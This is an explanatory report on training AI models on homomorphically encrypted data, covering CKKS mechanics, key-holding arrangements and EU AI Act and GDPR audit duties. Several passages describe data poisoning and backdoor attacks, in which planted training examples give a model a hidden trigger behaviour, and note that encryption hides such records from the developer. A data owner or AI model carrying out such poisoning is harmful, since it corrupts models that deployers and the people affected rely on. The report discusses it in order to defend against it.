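# Training AI on Homomorphically Encrypted Data: Can the Dataset Still Be Audited?

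## Encrypted training and the parties to it

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data it cannot read. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of a secret key can read it. In machine learning, the technique lets a company train a model on a hospital's or a bank's records without seeing any of them.

Encrypted training is designed to keep the organisation that trains a model (the developer) from seeing the records, but under laws and safety practice the developer is also expected to know something about them: whether they include unlawful or harmful material, whether they leave out some group of people, and whether somebody has planted records to give the model a hidden behaviour. Developers and regulators look for such things in a dataset audit, an examination of training data for content, origin or statistical properties. An auditor normally starts by opening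 the files, which a developer training on encrypted data cannot do.

### Encryption that permits arithmetic

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can turn readable data (plaintext) into encrypted data (ciphertext), but only the holder of the matching secret key can turn it back. Modern schemes add fresh random numbers to every encryption, so encrypting the same photograph twice gives two ciphertexts with nothing visible in common. A developer who suspects that a known file is in an upload therefore can't check by encrypting its own copy with the public key and comparing the two ciphertexts.

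Homomorphic ciphertexts can be stored and sent like ordinary ones, but they also allow arithmetic on the encrypted data. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. If 2 and 3 are encrypted separately and the two ciphertexts are added, decrypting the sum gives 5. The paper was written for nuclear inspectors, who also have to analyse data that its owners would rather not show them.

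A toy cipher shows how that can work. Suppose the key holder hides each number by adding a secret random mask between 0 and 99 and keeping only the last two digits. A mask of 41 turns 2 into 43, and a mask of 77 turns 3 into 80. A server that sees only 43 and 80 adds them to get 123 and keeps 23. The key holder adds the masks to get 118, keeps 18, and subtracts it from 23 to get 5. The server has added the two numbers without learning either. Real schemes use much more complex mathematics, work with a public key, and can also handle multiplication, but the server still computes on encrypted numbers and the key holder still decrypts the result.

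Pirillo and Colombo (2025), in *ReBoot*, give the general definition. Write E for encryption with the public key pk, and D for decryption with the secret key sk. The scheme is homomorphic for a function f if there is some function g on ciphertexts such that

f(x) = D(sk, g(E(pk, x))).

The server applies g to the ciphertext, and the key holder decrypts the result to get what f would have produced on the unencrypted data.

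A partially homomorphic scheme supports one operation, such as addition, any number of times, while a fully homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication without limit. Craig Gentry proposed the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt, so Gentry introduced bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation that reduces the noise so computation can continue. An exact scheme such as BFV computes on whole numbers and returns an exact answer, while an approximate scheme computes on real numbers and returns an answer with a small error. Machine learning mostly uses the approximate Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song (CKKS) scheme, because a model is a large collection of real numbers and tolerates small errors in them.

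Martindale and colleagues point out that addition and multiplication are enough to compute or adequately approximate most of what a neural network does. Lauter (2021), in *Private AI*, dates the first neural network run on homomorphically encrypted inputs to the CryptoNets paper of 2016. That network had been trained on unencrypted data; training on encrypted data is harder and came later.

### Who holds the key, and who can read what

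In *Better Incentives*, Xu (2025) sorts the parties to machine learning into model owners, data owners and overseers, and attributes much of the friction over private data to their conflicting incentives. In this report's terms, the developer trains the model and usually runs the server, the data owner supplies the records, and the auditor wants to know what the records contain. Encryption adds a fourth role, the key holder, who decides what anyone can read, so much depends on which of the other parties holds the key.

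In the simplest arrangement, one data owner encrypts its records, sends them to the developer, and keeps the key. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a client's own data. The client turns its text into vectors of numbers, encrypts them and uploads them. The server runs the model on the ciphertexts, computes the error, and updates the model without the client's help.

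The developer can't read the data or inspect the model it trains on that data. Training repeats one small calculation many times. The model makes a prediction, and the program subtracts the correct label to get an error, then shifts each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) slightly to reduce that error. In Pirillo and Colombo's system, the label is a ciphertext, so the error is also a ciphertext, as are the shift computed from it and the updated weight. Even if the developer picked the starting weights itself, it can't read the updated weights after a single update.

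*Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) presents this as an advantage for the client, since the provider can read neither the data nor the model, and a copy of the model is useless without the key. Zhang and colleagues' design hides somewhat less. It leaves the language model's original weights frozen and readable and encrypts only a small set of added weights, but those added weights hold everything the model has learned from the client's data.

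A developer who cannot look at the data also cannot test the finished model for bad behavior without the data owner's help, because the model's answers are ciphertexts that go back to the data owner for decryption. The developer therefore depends on the data owner for every readable fact, including whether the training worked. The data owner can decrypt the model and hand it over for ordinary testing. It can also decrypt the output of a check on the data and report the verdict, such as "match" or "no match". In both cases, the party under audit controls what the auditor learns. Sharing decrypted results may also be risky. *Silenzio* (2025), which describes outsourced training under a different homomorphic scheme, warns customers against sharing them with third parties because they could leak the secret key.

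Several data owners can split the key so that no single owner is in charge. In multiparty CKKS, each owner generates a share of the secret key, and the owners combine their shares into one public key without ever assembling the secret key. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decryption requires a quorum, whose size the parties fix in advance. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) allows any quorum of two or more in theory, but its implementation requires every client. Only a record's owner can read it, and nobody can read the trained model unless the quorum agrees to decrypt it.

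The split key may also make it possible for an outsider to audit the data. Kanpak and colleagues use an operation called a key switch, in which a quorum converts a ciphertext so that one chosen party can decrypt it with its own key. They use it to return a predicted label to whoever asked for the prediction, but it could also deliver a verdict to an auditor. However, the clients see only a ciphertext when the server asks them to decrypt, so they could not tell if a dishonest server submitted a piece of the model instead of the agreed result.

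Xu sketches an audit like this to check whether the models used in hospital emergency departments treat groups of patients fairly. Each hospital encrypts a summary of its data, a server adds up the summaries, and the regulator, who holds no key, sees only the fairness figure. This is better than having the hospital compute and report the figure itself, or give the regulator a key to all its patient data. But all the parties must agree before anyone can decrypt the result, so a hospital that expects a bad result can presumably refuse.

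In federated learning, the records never leave their owners. Each owner (a "client") trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the changed weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records, and sends the new model back for another round. The updates need encryption because they leak information about the records. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in a client's data. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the attack identified 25.3 per cent of the records that were in the data when the attacker had collected a client's updates over many rounds, compared with 0.18 per cent from a single snapshot.

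Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, show the basic encrypted version. A trusted outside authority gives all the clients the same secret key. Each client trains on readable data, encrypts its updates, and decrypts the averaged model when it comes back. The server can't read the updates or the model. Because the clients share a key, a dishonest client that obtained another's update could decrypt it.

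Stricter designs hide the model from the clients as well. *POSEIDON* combines federated learning with a split key, and nobody sees the model in plaintext during training. *HADES* (2026) credits it as the first to train a neural network this way. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, object that this turns training into a "black box". A client may unknowingly contribute poor or biased data, and the others have no good way to notice. They propose copying the encrypted model at chosen rounds, adding random noise to the copy to protect individual clients, and having all the clients jointly decrypt and test it. Training continues from the version without added noise, which stays encrypted. Inspecting the model this way can reveal that something has gone wrong, but not which records caused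 it.

Federated learning complicates a dataset audit because, unlike in the other arrangements, the developer does not have even an encrypted copy of the records. Any check on the data themselves has to run on the owner's premises.

### The honest-but-curious server

Nearly all of these systems come with a security guarantee that depends on an assumption about how the parties behave. The most common assumption is that the server is "honest-but-curious", or semi-honest. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, describe such an adversary as one that follows the prescribed protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the data it handles. A malicious adversary, by contrast, may deviate from the protocol in any way. An honest-but-curious cloud company runs the training program as agreed but keeps and studies a copy of everything it receives.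 Encryption protects the data from such a company because the copies are ciphertexts.

The assumption concerns the server, not the quality of the data. Correia and colleagues assume that all clients are honest, and they state that their framework does not protect against clients who poison the training. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) assumes that data owners supply well-formed inputs, and excludes attacks in which they forge data to make the protocol leak. Neither assumption is careless, since cryptographers design these systems to protect data owners from a prying server and state plainly where that protection ends.

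Defending against malicious parties would not close the gap either, because protocols that do so can force each party to compute correctly on its input but cannot make the input truthful. *UTrace* (2024) describes the most studied form of poisoning, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants training examples so that the model misclassifies anything that carries a certain trigger and behaves normally otherwise. A data owner can encrypt and upload such examples while following the protocol exactly. The cryptographer's suspicion falls on the developer, but an audit has to consider that the data owner may be at fault and that the developer needs to inspect the data.

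### Four more tools

Proposals for auditing encrypted data use tools from other areas of cryptography and from hardware. One such tool is a commitment, a short value, often computed with a hash function, that fixes a dataset or model without revealing it, so any later substitution can be detected. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system called Cerebro in which every party commits to its data before joint training. If the model later misbehaves, the parties must resubmit their data so Cerebro can check that nothing has changed, but a party that claims to have lost its original data is hard to deal with.

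A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the prover in the usual kind of proof must hold the hidden data unencrypted. A developer who has only ciphertexts therefore cannot produce such a proof about the underlying records, and the data owner has to do it.

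Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The standard example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. On its own, the protocol produces no proof that an outsider could check afterwards.

Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and certifies which program ran. Only that program can read the data inside the processor. Allen and colleagues explain that manufacturers design trusted hardware to resist hostile software, and that it is much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine.

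### The question

There are four main views on whether a developer or an outside auditor can still find out what it needs to know about training data it cannot read. The first is that it cannot, because nobody can vouch for data they cannot read. The second is that checks can run on the encrypted data, with the key holder decrypting only the result. The third is that cryptographic proofs can replace inspection, so that the data owner proves the required facts about a committed dataset and nobody else ever opens it. The fourth is that somebody should inspect the data in readable form, either before encryption or inside trusted hardware.

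## What governance asks about training data

A developer can meet some of its legal duties about training data by declaring where the data came from. Other duties require computing a statistic about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients over 70, or reading individual records. An authority may also demand to see the dataset itself. A developer that holds only ciphertexts can declare sources fairly easily but needs the key holder's help with almost everything else.

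Most of the relevant duties come from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were running late. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

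The table below lists the main duties. The GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

| Duty | Applies from | Access it presupposes | Can a developer with only ciphertexts do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training content (AI Act, Article 53) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Declaring sources | Yes, on the data owner's word |
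| Keep a copyright policy (AI Act, Article 53) | Same dates | Declaring sources | Yes, if the data owner checks for opt-outs |
| Post dataset documentation (California, AB 2013) | 1 January 2026 | Declaring sources | Yes, on the data owner's word |
| Have a lawful basis for using personal data (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Declaring sources | Yes, with the data owner's documents |
| Examine data for quality and bias (AI Act, Article 10) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Computing statistics; reading some records | Statistics only, and the key holder must decrypt them |
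| Guard against poisoning (AI Act, Article 15) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Reading single records | Only in part |
| Erase a person's data on request (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Finding single records | Only if the data owner points them out |
| Not possess child sexual abuse images (criminal law) | In force | Reading single records | It cannot check |
| Not market systems that generate such images without safeguards (AI Act, Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Reading single records, if the safeguard is data cleaning | Only with other safeguards |
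| Give authorities full access to datasets (AI Act, Article 74) | 2 August 2026 | Opening the data on demand | Not without the key holder |

### Who has to comply

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If a hospital pays a company to train a model on the hospital's encrypted records, keeps the key, and uses the model under its own name, the hospital would seem to be the provider. The duties would then fall on a party that can read the data.

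The conflict arises when the company that ran the training sells the model under its own name. That company is then the provider, so it is accountable for records it could never read.

A contract can shift some of the work. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The Article covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but does not list datasets. A data owner that only sends encrypted records may therefore fall outside it, while one that also runs checks for the developer is arguably supplying a service.

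Recital 67 of the Act, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding, also allows providers to use outside firms that offer certified compliance services, including verification of a dataset's integrity. A provider can therefore delegate the checking to a firm that can read the data, but the provider remains responsible.

### Declaring sources

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using an official template (European Commission, *Article 53*).

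The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires little detail about private data. Providers have to name large public datasets and the websites they scraped most heavily. For a private third-party dataset that is not publicly known, they only have to say in general terms whether it holds text or images, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and which languages it covers. They report the total amount of data in very broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

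A data owner could email all of this to the developer, who could publish it without decrypting anything. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data. The developer still takes a risk if the email is wrong, because the Commission expects summaries to be accurate and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 may leave gaps where information is unavailable, if they state and justify them. The notice makes no such allowance for newer models, so a developer could not safely cite encryption as a reason to leave a section blank.

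Article 53 also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law permits text and data mining of works to which the miner has lawful access, unless the rights holder has opted out. The policy must provide for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Websites often state an opt-out in a file that web crawlers read, so the natural time to check is when the work is collected, before it is encrypted. The template allows for this by having providers describe the opt-out protocols that they or, where applicable, their dataset suppliers honoured.

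A policy does not protect a developer whose data infringe copyright. The Commission's notice leaves providers responsible for collecting and processing data lawfully under other EU laws. In the United States, infringement does not require knowledge, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that it was unable to read the files. It could still argue that training is fair use.

California's AB 2013 works much like the EU summary. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, covering 12 categories of information, for any system released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of the categories: the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing,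 and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A data owner can provide each of these details for its own records.

The law may not survive in its present form. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn it in December 2025. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, reports that xAI regards information it obtained from others as its own trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year.

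The GDPR also requires whoever decides why and how to process personal data (the "controller") to have a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The evidence for this is mostly declarations, because a lawful basis depends mainly on how and why somebody collected the data, which the data owner's consent forms and contracts can show.

### Computing statistics

Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems, contains the most detailed rules on the data themselves. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures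 against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

Many governance questions about training data can be answered by counting. To find out whether a set of medical records represents women over 70, somebody needs the number of such women in the data, the total number of records, and the corresponding share among future patients. This doesn't require reading individual files, and an encrypted audit like the one Xu sketches for hospitals could supply the counts.

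Article 10 also allows several datasets to meet the standard in combination. Encrypted statistics could be especially useful here, since one hospital can count its own patients but can't tell whether the records of ten hospitals together are representative. But the counts are possible only if the records include the relevant attribute, so a dataset with no ethnicity column can't be broken down by ethnicity, whether or not it is encrypted.

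Attributes like ethnicity and health belong to the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which permits providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article also requires state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, for which encrypted computation seems a natural candidate.

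Another of its conditions is that the provider must make sure no other party receives or gains access to the sensitive data, which complicates outside audits. This appears to rule out sending readable records to an auditor for a bias check, though an auditor who received only a total would not be getting the records. It is less clear whether sending ciphertexts to another party would break the condition. That depends partly on whether ciphertexts count as personal data.

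Statistics cannot check everything Article 10 requires. If a hospital labels a healthy lung scan as cancerous, the total number of cancer labels barely changes. To find the error, a person or a program that can process the image has to compare the scan with its label.

### Reading single records

Data poisoning raises the same difficulty. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A developer with only ciphertexts can partly do this by verifying who sent each upload and limiting how much any one data owner contributes. But the developer would need the data owner's help to find planted examples, and the data owner may be the one who planted them.

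Erasure also concerns single records, because Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data deleted. A developer can delete a ciphertext without reading it if the data owner identifies the right one and it contains no one else's records. But the trained model may still reflect the deleted record, and removing that influence could require more encrypted training.

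Child sexual abuse images are the hardest case, because criminal law restricts the auditor as well as the developer. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional possession of such material "without right". US federal law punishes knowing possession. In England and Wales, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession an offence but allows a defence for anyone who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was.

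These rules favour a developer that cannot inspect its training data, at least until something gives it reason for suspicion. Under English law, it might not possess the images at all. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it. A developer without the key can't retrieve images from ciphertext either, so it could make the same argument, but a data owner with the key could not. However, the case was about deleted files, and a court might treat encrypted ones differently.

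An auditor who decrypts and opens suspect files may come to possess illegal images and needs a legal justification for doing so. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether a model can generate abuse images. Without authorisation, such testing is legally risky because it can create an illegal image. The proposal covers model outputs, so it would not obviously protect someone who searches a training set.

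The EU's newest rule has a similar focus. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from marketing systems that are meant to generate child sexual abuse material, or that can foreseeably generate it and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training, output controls and several others. They also accept legitimate testing of a system where national law provides a defence.

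A provider that can't clean its data could therefore rely on other safeguards, but most of those work only if somebody can read the model's answers. The official template for general-purpose models doesn't require data cleaning either. The European Commission calls measures to remove illegal content "advisable" when training data are likely to include it, and its first example is child sexual abuse material. These texts encourage developers to search their training data but don't flatly require it.

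### Whether encrypted records are personal data

If encrypted records are not personal data for a developer without the key, most of the GDPR does not apply to what the developer does with them. The closest ruling from the EU's highest court concerns coded names rather than encryption. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Unlike the Board, Deloitte could not match the codes to people.

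In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. According to the text of the judgment on Lexploria, the data can be treated as non-personal for a recipient only if the recipient can neither undo the protective measures nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking against other information. The case arose under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the Court said the definition of personal data must be read the same way in the GDPR.

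A developer without the key would seem to have a stronger case than Deloitte, which could read the comments. A comment may reveal its author, while ciphertext reveals nothing of its contents. But this is an inference from a ruling about a different technique. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* also points out that lacking the key is not enough by itself, because any reasonably available means of identification counts. A developer might have such means if its contract entitled it to ask for the key, or if it received decrypted results about somebody it could recognise.

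Official guidance is moving in the same direction but is not final. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes their approach as "relative", meaning that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The guidelines would replace a 2014 opinion that classed encryption with a secret key as pseudonymisation. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

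LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) suggests that coded clinical trial data may be anonymous for a drug company that has no access to the list of codes, but remain personal data for the clinic that keeps it. Freshfields reads the draft guidelines the same way. Neither interpretation binds regulators. The EDPB opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

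The data owner can read the records, so they remain personal data in its hands, and it needs a lawful basis for sharing them. The Court also held that the Board had to inform people whether or not the data were personal for Deloitte. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* takes this to mean that the Board had to name Deloitte as a possible recipient. By the same reasoning, a hospital would have to tell its patients that it shares their records with a developer, even if the records are encrypted. Patients would normally send erasure requests to the hospital.

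The GDPR gives a developer a legal reason not to look at the training data. If it receives even a small sample of readable patient records for an audit, those records are likely to be personal data in its hands, and it would then have duties under the GDPR. Receiving only a verdict or a total from the audit is safer, as long as the result can't be traced to a particular person.

### Opening the data to an authority

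Article 74(12) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to their training, validation and testing datasets, through remote tools if necessary. Authorities can see the system's source code only as a last resort, when they need it to assess compliance and audits based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

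Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities presumably have little use for the power the Article grants before then.

A provider could hand over a set of ciphertexts, but that would hardly be full access if the authority could not read them. Article 74 makes no exception for data that the provider itself cannot read. But it limits access to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's task, which leaves some room for compromise. An authority investigating bias might accept a decrypted statistic or a sample examined under controlled conditions, but one looking for a particular illegal file probably would not.

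The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Its officials may enter premises, examine and copy data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", and demand explanations from staff. The Office can also appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

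These powers are aimed at "operators", which covers providers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system), importers and a few others. A hospital that supplies records and also uses the resulting system is a deployer, so national authorities can use these powers on it. A data broker that only sells encrypted records is not an operator, and the Act gives authorities no evident way to make it decrypt them. The provider would need a contract that obliges the key holder to decrypt the records when an authority demands it. If several owners have split the key, the provider would need this commitment from enough of them to decrypt the records.

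## How CKKS lets a server train on data it cannot read

A server can only add CKKS ciphertexts, multiply them, and shift numbers along an encrypted list. Training has to consist entirely of these operations, and so does any audit check that runs before decryption. They are enough to train a small language model, though its designers have to replace several of the usual parts.

### From numbers to ciphertexts

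CKKS works on polynomials because one polynomial can represent a list of numbers as its values at agreed points. The polynomial 1 + 2X equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2, so it represents the list (3, 5). The polynomial 4 − X represents (3, 2) at the same points. Their product equals 9 at the first point and 10 at the second, so multiplying the two polynomials once multiplies both pairs of numbers.

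Cryptographers call the positions in the list "slots". A CKKS polynomial has N coefficients, where N is a power of two called the ring degree, and it carries N/2 slots. Zhang and colleagues set N to 65,536, so each of their ciphertexts holds 32,768 numbers. Multiplying two such polynomials would normally give one with almost twice as many coefficients. To prevent that, the scheme replaces X^N with −1 wherever it appears. The agreed points are complex numbers for which X^N equals −1, so the replacement doesn't change the values in the slots.

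The coefficients must be whole numbers, so the data owner multiplies the polynomial by a scaling factor Δ and rounds. A Δ of 1000 keeps about three decimal places. Call the unscaled polynomial m. To encrypt Δm with the secret key s, the data owner picks a random polynomial a and a small random error e, and computes the pair

c0 = Δm + e − a·s (mod q), c1 = a.

Here "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large number q, the modulus. The key holder decrypts by computing

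c0 + c1·s ≈ Δm + e (mod q)

and dividing by Δ. The random part cancels and the small error stays. (A public key is in effect a published encryption of zero, which anyone can scramble further and add a message to.)

The same steps work with ordinary numbers in place of polynomials. Let Δ be 1000, q be 100,000,000 and the secret key s be 7. The data owner scales 1.5 to 1500, and an error of 2 makes it 1502. If a is 31,415,926, then c0 is the remainder when 1502 − 7 × 31,415,926 is divided by q, which is 80,090,020. The server receives 80,090,020 and 31,415,926. The key holder computes 80,090,020 + 7 × 31,415,926 = 300,001,502, keeps the last eight digits to get 1502, and divides by Δ to get 1.502. Anyone could guess a key of 7, but a real key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients.

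### Adding, multiplying and running out of room

The server adds two ciphertexts by adding their first parts together and their second parts together. Suppose the data owner also encrypts 2.0, and an error of −1 turns 2000 into 1999. The sum decrypts to 3501, which represents 3.501.

Multiplication is more complicated. If the second ciphertext is the pair (d0, d1), then

(c0 + c1·s)(d0 + d1·s) = c0d0 + (c0d1 + c1d0)·s + c1d1·s².

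The server can compute c0d0, c0d1 + c1d0 and c1d1 without knowing s. These form a three-part ciphertext, and decryption multiplies the last part by s². In a step called relinearisation, the server turns the ciphertext back into an ordinary pair using a key that the key holder made in advance by encrypting s² under s.

In the example, the product is 1502 × 1999 = 3,002,498. Both factors carried a scale of 1000, so the product carries a scale of a million. The server therefore "rescales", dividing the ciphertext by 1000 and rounding. This leaves 3002, which the key holder decodes as 3.002. The correct answer is 3, and the extra 0.002 comes from the errors added during encryption. (Rounding the ciphertext adds a little more, which the example ignores.)

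Rescaling also divides the modulus, here from 100,000,000 to 100,000. If the server now multiplied the result by 1999 again, it would get 6,000,998, which exceeds the new modulus. Only the remainder, 998, would be left, and the key holder would decode it as roughly 0.001 instead of 6. A ciphertext therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, and cryptographers call each one a level. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a setup that allows nine. Multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number also uses up a level, but adding does not.

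Addition and multiplication act slot by slot, so a server that needs the total of a list must first move numbers from different slots into the same one. It does this by rotation, which shifts every number by a fixed number of places and uses no level. To add up (1, 2, 3, 4), the server rotates the list by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds it to the original, giving (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that result by one place and adds again, which puts the total, 10, in every slot. A list of 32,768 numbers takes 15 such rounds.

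When the levels run out, the server must bootstrap. The key holder supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key in advance, and the server uses it to evaluate the decryption formula without decrypting anything. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number that allows more multiplications.

The hard part of bootstrapping is taking the remainder modulo q, which no polynomial can compute exactly. Conventional methods approximate it with a long polynomial that uses many levels. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) builds on an earlier method that places each number on a circle of circumference q. Adding a multiple of q to a number leaves its point on the circle unchanged, so the point depends only on the remainder. The height of the point approximates that remainder, because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle.

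CKKS bootstrapping restores levels, but it keeps the errors already in the number and adds new ones. Zhang and colleagues give a worst-case error of about one part in 12,000 for the version they use.

### Exact schemes

CKKS lets the encryption error mix with the last digits of the data. An exact scheme has to keep the two apart, so it multiplies the data by a much larger scaling factor. Li and Micciancio explain that CKKS's errors grow much more slowly because it avoids this large factor. CKKS can therefore compute for longer before it needs to bootstrap, and some applications never need to.

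The exact schemes BFV and BGV also pack many numbers into one ciphertext, but they take much longer to bootstrap. Köstler and Guimarães report that the fastest way to bootstrap a BFV ciphertext now goes through CKKS. TFHE, another exact scheme, typically handles one small value at a time and can apply any lookup table to it while bootstrapping, so it suits comparisons and other yes-or-no questions. CKKS is better at multiplying large tables of real numbers, which makes up most of training.

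The small error in CKKS also creates a security risk when the key holder shares decrypted results. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues examine this risk in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*.

### Why a program cannot branch on an encrypted value

An ordinary program decides what to do next by looking at its data. To count elderly patients, it checks each age and adds one to the count if the age is over 70. A server holding an encrypted age can't tell whether to add one. If its behaviour did depend on the age, anyone watching the server would learn something about the patient.

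Instead, the server does the work for both outcomes and blends them:

b × (result if true) + (1 − b) × (result if false),

where b is an encrypted 1 or 0. In the patient count, this amounts to adding b for every record.

The server still has to compute b, but a comparison is not a polynomial because its result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The server can approximate the jump with a steep polynomial, but the results are unreliable near the threshold. Comparing whole-number ages with 70.5 rather than 70 avoids most of these errors, because every age is then at least 0.5 from the threshold. This adjustment doesn't help with a continuous quantity, such as the score a classifier gives to a suspicious image, which can fall arbitrarily close to any threshold.

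Because the server can't branch on encrypted values, it has to process every record in full, even if the first one already determines the result. It can't discard a record that looks poisoned, though it can multiply that record's effect by an encrypted zero. It also can't stop training when the model stops improving, so someone has to set the number of passes through the data beforehand.

Polynomial approximations also work only within a certain range. Rho and colleagues' standard bootstrapping handles numbers between −1 and 1, and their extended version handles numbers between about −1 million and 1 million. Outside the range, the output is meaningless, and the server gets no error message. A data owner who uploaded extreme values, by accident or on purpose, could probably ruin a training run without the developer noticing until somebody decrypted a result.

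### One encrypted training step

The smallest possible model has a single weight w and predicts y as w·x. Suppose the server holds encryptions of x = 2, y = 3 and w = 1, and uses an unencrypted learning rate of 0.1.

1. It multiplies w by x to get the prediction, 2.
2. It subtracts y to get the error, −1.
3. It multiplies the error by x to get the gradient, −2, which gives the direction and size of the correction.
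4. It multiplies the gradient by 0.1 and subtracts the result from w, giving 1.2.

With the new weight, the prediction is 2.4, which is closer to 3. All these values except the learning rate are ciphertexts. Each step takes three multiplications in a row, so nine levels allow three steps before the server has to bootstrap.

A language model has many layers with millions of weights, and some of its functions are not polynomials. Rho and colleagues redesigned a small one to suit encryption. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues kept that design in their system, Felid, and found more efficient ways to run it. Both teams used a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with two layers instead of the usual twelve.

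The client looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, then encrypts and uploads the vectors. It does the lookup before encrypting because a lookup is a kind of branching, which would take a lot of computation on encrypted text. A text of 128 tokens becomes 98,304 numbers, enough to fill three ciphertexts. Any check on the upload therefore has to work with vectors rather than the text itself, and the server can't tell whether the vectors came from real text.

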